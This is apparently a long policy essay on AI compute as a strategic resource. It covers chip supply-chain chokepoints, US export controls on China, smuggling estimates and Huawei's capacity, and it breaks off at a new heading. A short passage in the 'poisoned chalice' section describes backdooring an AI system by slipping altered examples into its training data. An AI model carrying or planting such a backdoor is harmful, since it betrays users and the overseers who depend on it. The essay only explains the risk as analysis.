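Churchill chose oil, and in 1914 the government bought a controlling share in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which produced oil in Persia. This was a reasonable gamble for Britain. Better boilers could not have made coal as good as oil, but the government could reduce its new dependence on foreign oil by owning a supplier, buying from several countries and protecting the tankers with the strongest navy in the world. The same choice would have been much riskier for a country whose enemies controlled the sea.

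The Pentagon faced a similar choice in the 1980s. It got 75 percent of its gallium arsenide for one type of transistor from abroad, mainly from Japanese companies, and used the material in radar and missile guidance. It depended most on foreign suppliers for advanced chips, structural materials and fibre optics, which were also among the technologies improving American weapons. If the Pentagon had bought only from American firms, it would have been safer from a supply cut-off but would probably have had worse weapons.

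Markets can also make dependence less dangerous than it looks. Ding and Dafoe cite a study by the political scientists Eugene Gholz and Daryl Press on how adaptation reduces the risk that oil poses to American security. An embargo by one exporter does less harm when tankers can change course and other producers can pump more. Such adaptation offered Japan little protection in 1941, because its main supplier was the United States, which it was preparing to fight.

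### The poisoned chalice

A hostile supplier may do more damage by continuing to deliver than by cutting off supply. Ding and Dafoe describe a "poisoned-chalice logic", in which an adversary tampers with a part before it reaches the buyer. For example, a chip might contain a hidden circuit that disables a radar on command. The firm that buys the chip cares mostly about price and performance, and it would not suffer all of the harm if an air defence system failed in a war.

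Data can carry the same risk. An attacker can create a backdoor, a hidden weakness to exploit later, by slipping altered examples into an AI system's training data. Ding and Dafoe cite research suggesting that changing a single example can be enough. Developers train large models on far too many examples to check each one by hand.

Some of the usual protections against a cut-off don't protect against tampering, and some make it more likely. A stockpile is no help if the chips in it have been tampered with. Additional suppliers make a shortage less likely but give more people the opportunity to tamper. If each supplier has an independent 2 percent chance of being compromised, a buyer with five suppliers faces a risk of almost 10 percent that at least one of them is (1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096). With five suppliers, though, the bad parts might be only a fifth of the total, and engineers could compare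 them with the others. A government that fears both cut-offs and tampering should therefore spend part of its budget on inspecting the parts it receives, as well as on securing more of them.

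## Which parts of AI production are strategic

A few firms control some stages of AI production, but anyone with an internet connection can copy what other stages produce. Like machine tools, AI is therefore too broad a category for the label "strategic" to be very useful.

### Making the chips

A lithography machine prints circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that makes machines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which factories need to make the best chips. It also has an estimated 98.7 percent of the market for immersion machines, the most advanced of the older type, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. China planned to build about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML installs roughly 130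 in a typical year. Many parts of the Chinese machines come from Japan, so a factory that switched to them would still depend partly on foreign suppliers.

China is further behind in EUV. A prototype in Shenzhen produced EUV light but, as of August 2026, had not printed a wafer. Beijing wants it to produce chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a different, 15-watt light source in October. ASML's sources deliver about 600 watts.

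The experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. The later dates look more plausible, because a light source is only one part of the machine. One of the experts, Ahn Jin-ho, has also yet to hear of anyone using in mass production a simpler lithography machine that China announced years ago. He suspects that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

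A factory without EUV can expose the same layer several times on an older machine. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, does this, but the method is slower and more expensive, and each extra step can spoil the chip. Epoch AI expects that until 2030, SMIC's best process will fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as that of its Taiwanese competitor TSMC.

TSMC dominates fabrication, the manufacture of chips that other firms design. It held 75 percent of contract chipmaking in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6 percent for Samsung and 5 percent for SMIC, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). These figures include simple, older chips. For the most advanced chips, TSMC's share is about 90 percent, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS.

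Intel and Samsung both had products from the newest generation of chips, 2-nanometre, on the market before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But a factory also needs a high yield, meaning that most of its chips work. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* reports that Samsung's yields were too low for large orders and that Intel's would not reach the industry standard until 2027. Engineers improve yields mostly by making chips and finding out what went wrong, so the cumulative logic applies as well as the dependency logic.

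Nvidia and Google both get their AI chips from TSMC. Export controls already keep Chinese developers from buying the most advanced chips it makes, so an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan would probably set American developers back more than Chinese ones.

An AI chip also needs a constant supply of data from memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this with stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor, connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Three firms share the HBM market. SK Hynix had 50 percent in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and the American company Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reports that analysts put CXMT, the main Chinese producer, three to four years behind. That lead may not be very secure, since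 CXMT's share of the overall memory chip market rose from 4 to 10 percent in a year.

### Chip design and software

Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, but chip design is easier to replace than the stages above. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design AI chips. Huawei's main problem is getting enough memory and a factory that can manufacture a better design.

Nvidia also benefits from CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips. CUDA has network effects, because demanding customers expose its faults and Nvidia fixes them for everyone. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. Epoch AI recounts that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers may improve CANN by having to use it.

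Chip designers need specialized software to lay out billions of transistors. Three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, sell most of it. Beijing is redirecting a $47.5 billion state fund towards lithography and this design software, which suggests that it considers them two of its worst gaps.

Solving one of these problems can expose the next. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied on Chinese memory alone, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and get 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, so its output would be nearly 200 times as large (73 × 2.7 = 197). By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage should shrink to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, so its output would still be about 100 times as large (11 × 9 = 99). Stockpiled and smuggled HBM and simpler memory raise Huawei's actual output in 2026 to a little under 4 percent of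 Nvidia's.

### Data centres and electricity

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The United States has about 75 percent of the capacity of AI supercomputers, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent, according to IAPS. Data centres are a chokepoint mainly because the chips in them are, since a country that can get the chips can build the rest in a few years.

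The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power by January 2026, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Electricity fits the infrastructure logic, but the dependency logic hardly applies where a country generates its own. A shortage of power lines can delay a data centre for years, but a foreign rival usually can't cause that shortage.

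### Data, people, algorithms and weights

Developers train models largely on text that anyone can collect from the internet, so no country has much of a monopoly on data. Private and military data are harder for competitors to get. A navy's sonar recordings, for example, may take decades to gather and are not publicly available.

Skilled people are at least as important as data, but nobody has a good way of counting them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry and colleagues (2024), notes that citation counts favour older researchers and vary between fields, and that civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control people. It can grant or refuse visas, but it can't ration engineers as it rations chips. IAPS cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. That is good evidence that compute is scarce, but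 it does little to show that people matter less, since a cheap input can be irreplaceable, as the rayon fibre was.

Algorithms, the methods by which models learn, are easy to copy once someone has published them. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method. AI companies now publish less than they used to, which may delay competitors by months. Companies can also keep model weights secret, but a thief needs only one copy, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

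The table brings these layers together. Nobody measures replacement times for data, people or algorithms, so those entries are rough judgements.

| Layer | Concentration, 2025–26 | Main logic | Time to replace | Can others be excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML 100% | Cumulative, dependency | China: 4 to more than 10 years | Yes |
| Immersion lithography | ASML about 99% | Cumulative, dependency | China: several years | Yes, but China already has many machines |
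| Advanced fabrication | TSMC about 90% | Cumulative, dependency | Intel: perhaps from 2027; China: after 2030 | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Dependency | China: 3 to 4 years | Mostly; some is smuggled |
| AI chip design and its software | Nvidia 80–95%; three firms sell most design software | Cumulative | China: 3 to 4 years behind until at least 2030 | Mostly |
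| Data centres | US 75%, China 15%, EU 5% | Infrastructure | A few years, given chips and power | Yes |
| Electricity | Spread across many countries | Infrastructure | Years for new plants and lines | Rarely |
| Data | Public data widely available; military data held by each state | Cumulative | Hours to copy, years to collect | Only if secret |
| Skilled people | No reliable count | Infrastructure | Months to hire, years to train | Partly, through visas |
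| Algorithms | Mostly published; the newest held by a few developers | Infrastructure | Months | Only while secret |
| Model weights | A few American and Chinese developers | Infrastructure, weakly cumulative | Months to match, hours to copy | Only while secret |

### Why attention settled on compute

In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (CSET, 2020), Ben Buchanan called data, algorithms and computing power the "AI triad". He summarised AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan thought compute gave the United States an unusually durable advantage, because few firms make advanced chips and a government can license their export. He considered data overrated by comparison.

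Developers' behaviour supported this emphasis on compute. The amount they used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew about 350 million-fold in 13 years. Sastry and colleagues added that compute is feasible to control because it has four properties that no other part of the triad combines. It is detectable because large clusters of chips need a lot of power and cooling, and excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, so a government has to deal with only a few firms.

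### The four properties since 2024

Detectability has weakened most. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight, draws about 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Ten sites with 2,000 chips each would draw about 2.6 megawatts apiece and look like ordinary data centres. Spreading the chips out slows training, because they have to exchange results. In one of Nvidia's current systems, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to others in its rack but only 100 outside it, and links between cities are slower still. Developers can reduce the delay by having each site work for longer between exchanges. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but less accurately when a developer splits the work between providers.

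Most AI compute now goes into running models rather than training them. Sastry and colleagues noted this in 2024, citing Amazon's estimate of 90 percent for its own cloud. A single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, so individual uses are harder to detect than an enormous training run, and an inspector looking only for such a run would miss most of what a country does with AI. But running millions of copies at once takes an enormous number of chips, so heavy use makes a country's total stock of chips more important.

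Chips are still excludable, though some reach excluded buyers. Engineers who took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processor parts from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

Although chips are easy to count, they have become harder to compare. Nvidia's B300 performs 6.75 times as many low-precision operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950DT but moves data to and from memory only twice as fast. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the Ascend, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can write its answers, so a control based only on operations per second would overstate the difference between the chips for some of the most common work.

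The chip supply chain is as concentrated as ever at its narrowest points, and TSMC's share of contract chipmaking rose from 71 to 75 percent between mid-2025 and the third quarter of 2026. But Ansari warns that the opportunity to use this concentration is closing. Meters built into chips, which could show whether a country was keeping an agreement, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread. Work begun in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034, by which time China might have its own EUV machines. TSMC's rising share does not keep the opportunity open, because a rival could escape this leverage with a single supply chain of its own, even a small and inefficient one.

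Gains in training efficiency call the importance of compute into question. In late 2024 DeepSeek-V3 matched the performance of GPT-4, released the year before, at roughly a tenth of the training cost. IAPS replies that developers who find a more efficient method also use it to train larger models, and that no leading company has ever had enough compute. If methods become ten times as efficient, a country with a tenth of its rival's chips can do what the rival did before, while the rival can do ten times more. IAPS is therefore right about who leads, but both countries now have the older ability. If that ability is dangerous, a limit on compute has only delayed its spread.

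### Compute and military capability

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that US policy has confused the compute behind a model with the danger it poses. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, running on Nvidia Jetson Orins, small computers roughly a fourteenth as powerful as the company's H200 data-centre chip. The Chinese dataset *Zhousidun* is meant for training a model to find the radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Neither use needs a frontier model, so no plausible limit on large clusters would prevent either one.

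Gupta and Reddie also think the policy is unstable because its goal is vague. The US government never defined the "weaponization" it wanted to stop, so officials could loosen the limits for commercial reasons without showing that any danger had passed. Gupta and Reddie would instead test what systems can do, such as whether they can find targets in poor images or write working cyberattacks, and set hardware limits based on the results. They admit that developers could tune their systems to such tests, and they do not claim that compute is irrelevant.

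Their examples are convincing for drones and target recognition but less so for cyberattacks, where the ability to turn security fixes into attacks came from large general models. The examples also show only that compute is a poor measure of danger, and an asset can be dangerous without being strategic in Ding and Dafoe's sense. A small model that recognises tanks is much like a machine gun, because an army and its enemies can both buy it. Compute can still be strategic because of its combined value to research, industry and the armed forces. Keeping a lead over China and stopping drones from finding destroyers therefore require different policies, and a compute limit helps mostly with the first.

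### Oil, uranium and electricity

In *Digital oil*, Russell and McGravey (2025) prefer to compare chips and AI with oil rather than nuclear technology, because private firms dominate both industries, states compete over both, and both have vulnerable supply chains. IAPS makes the same comparison and notes that advanced chip production is even more concentrated than oil production. Embargoes, stockpiles and attempts to secure friendly suppliers would all follow from the analogy, and all have happened.

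The comparison with oil is misleading about timing, because an army stops when its oil runs out, while chips keep working for years. Suppose two countries have a million chips each, and one is cut off while the other doubles its stock every year. After three years the second has eight million. The first can still do everything it could when the embargo began, and is weaker only relative to the second. A chip embargo therefore does little damage at first and more each year. Unlike the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, it sets no date by which the target's forces must stop moving, though leaders who expect to fall further behind every year may still prefer to act early.

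Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium because a state that wants a bomb needs large, conspicuous plants to enrich uranium, and inspectors can account for the material. The comparison suggests that inspections and treaties could help control AI chips too. But weapons-grade uranium in a warehouse is good reason for suspicion, whereas AI chips in a warehouse may be used to forecast the weather or answer a bank's customers. The comparison is most useful before a model is trained, because running a trained model can take far fewer chips than training it.

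Electricity is a better analogy than oil for how AI is used. If AI is like electricity, a country gains most by spreading it through its economy, as Ding argues, and denying it to others matters less. A chip is also more like a generator than like oil, and compute, like electricity, is lost if nobody uses it when it is available. Dozens of countries can build generators, however, but only ASML can build the machines needed to make the best chips. Electricity also loses value over long distances, while a data centre in Virginia can easily serve a customer in Jakarta or cut that customer off.

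None of the three comparisons works for model weights. Unlike stealing oil or uranium, copying weights doesn't leave the owner with less, but it does create a new competitor.

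## The argument for denying AI chips to a rival

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in 2023 that such chips could help China develop advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance systems, partly through AI models trained on them. Nvidia has little reason to weigh these risks, because it earns the price of each chip it sells in China, while the whole country and its allies bear any harm to American security.

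That externality gives the government a reason to take an interest, but the case for denial needs more. It rests on five premises:

1. Compute largely determines how capable a country's AI is.
2. The states that control the chip supply chain can restrict a rival's access to it.
3. The rival cannot replace the restricted chips within the period that matters.
4. The restrictions cost the controlling states less than they gain.
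5. The controlling states can put the resulting lead to use.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 percent (0.8⁵). But most of the premises are matters of degree. For example, a restriction that stops two thirds of the chips is still useful, though less so than one that stops them all.

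Anthropic defends a version of this argument, saying that the United States and its allies already have the advantage and mainly have to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit if the government agreed.

### The rules up to January 2026

US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16).

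| Date | What changed | Main limits for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment | Licence required for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and data links of at least 600 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023 | Tighter chip rule, with a companion rule on equipment | A TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself; some weaker chips also need a licence if they pack enough performance into a small area |
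| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory (HBM) added | Licence required for memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing to most other countries | Chip limits for China largely unchanged |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China | Applied to a chip below the earlier limits |
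| January 2026 | Case-by-case review in place of a presumption of denial | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second |

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded both limits. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same as its best chips but had slower links between chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. BIS closed this gap in 2023.

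*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares Nvidia's best chip with the best one it could export under each set of rules. Under the 2025 rules, the best exportable chip was the H20, and the B300, the best chip available to American buyers, had 23.6 times its total processing performance (TPP). Once Washington agreed to H200 exports, the ratio fell to 3.54, the same as under the 2022 rule. The ratio of TPP per dollar fell from 5.16 to 2.57.

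These ratios compare the chips' rated performance and leave out memory. The B300 moves data to and from memory only about 1.7 times as fast as the H200, so the gap is smaller for work that depends on memory speed. The ratios also change quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. If that continues and the limit stays at 21,000, the fixed limit will become stricter relative to new chips each year, and the gap will grow from 3.54 times to about 7 by the middle of 2027.

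The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attached conditions to the easing. The seller must show that exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen the people who use them remotely. The volume limit matters most in the long run because American customers will eventually stop buying the H200, and the number that China may buy will then stop growing.

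### Compute and the lead in models

Chinese models are not far behind American ones, though one would expect them to be if compute largely determined capability. MeriTalk, a technology news site, reported from Stanford University's AI Index that the best American model was ahead by 2.7 percent in March 2026, though the United States had more than ten times as many data centres as any other country. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, concluded from the same evidence that China had almost closed the gap. The lag of a few months in open-weight models also suggests that the gap is small.

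One possible explanation is that Chinese developers had more compute than the rules were meant to allow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, says they are close to American developers because they used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented Nvidia chips in other countries, and trained their own models on the outputs of American ones. Following also costs less than leading, because a developer who knows that a method works does not have to pay for the experiments in which other methods failed.

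Both explanations are compatible with the view that compute matters, but they make that view hard to test, because nobody has yet seen what Chinese developers can do with only the chips the US government intends them to have. In November 2026 the government and American developers acted against all three sources at once. Parekh imagines the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months. If the chips do stop arriving and the lag is still a few months at the end of 2027, the premise will look much weaker.

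Compute also limits how many copies of a model a country can run, which a ranking of the best models doesn't measure. Two countries can have equally good models while one can run twenty times as many copies for its scientists, companies and armed forces. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) quotes the view that a compute advantage "compounds into a broader economic advantage over time". This is plausible only if firms find enough useful work for the extra copies, which depends on how widely AI has spread through the economy.

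Chinese developers seem to think they need more compute. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026), Chinese technology leaders played down hopes of overtaking the United States that January. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after failing to train a model on Huawei's chips is stronger evidence than these statements, because people who want permission to buy foreign chips have some reason to complain about a shortage.

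### How many restricted chips reached China

Nobody has a reliable count of the restricted chips in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the Nvidia chips among them use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If they were all H100s, which use 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, there would be about 1.2 million of them. Newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity.

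Some of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. China's figures for 2026 show 75 times as much server trade with Taiwan as Taiwan's own figures do. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that such mismatches are normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which the controls do not cover. But the average price is far too high for ordinary servers, so Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the machines contain AI chips. They put the value at $11 billion or more in 2026.

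A high average price is good evidence that the total includes some AI servers, but not of how many. The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts also draws on private sources that outsiders cannot check, and SemiAnalysis sells this kind of data. Prosecutions provide a lower bound that is easier to defend. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* quotes a congressional committee chairman as saying that one $2.5 billion case would be the largest export-control violation in American history.

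Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. On this measure, Huawei will make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, according to Epoch AI. China also has remote access to about a million in other countries, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Adding the 1.2 million from SemiAnalysis gives about 3 million.

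The total of 3 million is rough because it combines one year's production with chips that arrived over several years. It is still about three and a half times what Huawei makes in a year, so Huawei's output alone badly understates China's compute. But it is only about 13 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will make in 2026. The restrictions let many chips through and still seem to keep China from getting most of the world's new compute.

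### Whether China can replace the chips

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Nvidia's total computing power at roughly 25 times Huawei's.

Memory is the main reason. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use simpler, slower memory, and the rest will depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Those firms bought more than 10 million stacks before the December 2024 rule restricting HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The rule came 26 months after Washington's first chip rule, and the delay probably gave Huawei about two years of extra production.

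Huawei is trying to fill the gap with its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports a design with twice the data connection density of the two Korean firms' current products. The design will not help much until someone can manufacture it in quantity. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming the source.

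More smuggling would not close the gap either. In one of Epoch AI's scenarios for 2028, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers can supply that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Satellite images of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia provide evidence of the shortage. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied the site for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They counted the cooling units in the images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. Their estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

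The estimate for Horinger is highly uncertain. Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2, so the gap is large even at the top of the range. But this compares only the largest single sites, not the two countries' totals. China could have many sites of this size, and Cottier and Bye think two others probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

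Chinese companies are also short of money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Some of the gap would therefore remain even if Washington lifted every control. But if Alibaba spent half of its budget on B300s at $40,000 each, it could buy about 220,000 a year. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, one company would gain about 550,000 H100-equivalents a year, nearly two thirds of Huawei's entire output. The chip controls therefore seem to limit Chinese developers more than money does.

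### Larger systems, cheap power and time

Better connections between chips can get more work out of each one, but they can't make up for chips that Huawei was unable to build. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that China does not need to match Nvidia chip for chip if it can connect enough weaker chips into one efficient system. Huawei plans systems of up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. Epoch AI considers connecting chips Huawei's strongest area, though chips at opposite ends of such a system have to share crowded connections, and Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how well the system performs despite this.

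China's rapid expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap with the United States in AI, according to Yew and Wen (2026) in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. Electricity matters because Huawei's chips use more of it for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that the site uses 170 megawatts for computing, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 for a real H100. A country with plenty of electricity can tolerate this inefficiency. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that limited grid capacity, permits and political opposition are making the American lead in data centres fragile. If American companies cannot power the chips they buy, Nvidia's larger output will give the United States less of an advantage.

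Software is improving too. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train new ones. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If the chips were 910Cs, the cluster would have equalled about 38,000 H100s, less than half of Horinger's capacity, so the hardware for such a run exists in China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years but says they can train on domestic ones at a higher cost. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome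 the American curbs, but this claim does not fit any of the production figures.

How well the premise holds therefore depends on how long "the period that matters" is. The premise looks very strong until 2028. For 2030, Epoch AI considered an optimistic case in which China expands its HBM production 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia should make in 2028, but half to three quarters of what it will make in 2026. China would have enough chips to do much of what worries American officials today, even though Huawei would still be far behind.

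The forecasts diverge after 2030. A comment on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States by then, if it masters extreme ultraviolet lithography while American companies run short of power. Over long periods, imitators have tended to catch up. Del Sozzo and colleagues recall that Britain restricted exports of textile machinery and know-how during the Industrial Revolution and failed completely to keep them from America and continental Europe. The premise is therefore reasonable for someone who expects the decisive years of AI to come before 2030, but not for someone who expects a rivalry of several decades.

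### The cost of refusing to sell

Nvidia bore the most visible cost. The licence requirement for the H20 left it with unsold stock and a charge of several billion dollars. Geopolitechs reports that in the following quarter Nvidia sold no H20s in China and its H20 sales fell by $4 billion. Yet its data-centre computing revenue was $33.8 billion, only 1 percent lower than in the previous quarter and 50 percent higher than a year earlier. Other customers wanted nearly everything Nvidia could make. While chips are scarce, refusing one buyer costs the seller little, but it would cost much more in a slump.

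Chipmaking equipment is a harder case. Ding and Dafoe point out that American firms had about half the world market, which gave Washington leverage over China. But the equipment industry also fits the cumulative logic. Under that logic, a country wants its firms to sell as much as possible, because sales pay for research and give firms experience. If only American firms stop selling to China, European and Japanese competitors can take the orders.

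Suppose an American and a Japanese toolmaker each sell $10 billion of machines a year, including $3 billion to China, and spend 15 percent of sales on research. Each has a research budget of $1.5 billion. If the US government stops the American firm's sales to China and the Japanese firm takes them over, the American firm's research budget falls to $1.05 billion and the Japanese firm's rises to $1.95 billion. China still gets its machines, and the American firm has to compete everywhere else against a company that spends nearly twice as much on research.

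A commenter on the 2022 rule similarly warned BIS that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that only one country imposes. The sensible response is to restrict the machines that no foreign competitor can supply, or to persuade the competitors' governments to impose the same limits. Without either, controls on equipment can easily do more harm than good.

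Denying chips to China could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, because Chinese companies that can't buy TSMC's best chips have less to lose if a war destroys its factories. Nobody can say how much this affects Beijing's decisions, which also depend on many other considerations. The risk is harder to put in dollars than Nvidia's lost sales, but a government that counts only those sales leaves out the possibility of war, which it fears more than any other outcome.

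### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive for most of this period, argued for years against denying chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes his view that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". On this view, continued sales will keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's chips and software, and deprive Huawei of customers who would have funded its next chip and found the faults in its software. The sales will also fund American research and leave Washington the option of cutting China off later.

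The argument about software is the strongest of these, because programmers who have built their software on Nvidia's CUDA are reluctant to switch. The other arguments are weaker while Huawei is short of memory. Huawei can probably sell every chip it makes, so for now selling China an H200 adds to its compute without taking a sale from Huawei. This may change after 2028, when Chinese factories should be able to make many more chips. The threat of cutting China off later is also weak, because chips already delivered keep working for years.

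The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Actual sales were far lower. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 320,000 a year. The US government took 25 percent of the revenue, which would be roughly $600 million for the quarter.

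Beijing's conduct is the best test of the claim that sales create dependence. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, found that China was admitting H200 chips only case by case. Each company involved reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. That requirement was hard to reconcile with the American rule, which eased sales only to users inside China and still presumed that license applications for Chinese companies' sites abroad would be denied.

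Chinese companies wanted the chips and their government rationed them, as the dependency logic predicts. Beijing seems to have decided to admit enough foreign chips to relieve the shortage but not enough to ruin Huawei's market. If so, Washington cannot keep China dependent by offering to sell it chips, because Beijing decides how much to depend on them.

This doesn't prove that selling would always have failed. Beijing might have been less cautious if Washington had never imposed controls, and Chinese officials had fewer reasons to distrust American suppliers in 2020 than in 2026. But ending the controls now would not restore that trust, because Chinese planners have seen the rules change several times in four years. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) describes how the supply stopped again in November 2026, this time while Nvidia still had permission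 to sell.

### Did the controls produce efficient, open Chinese models?

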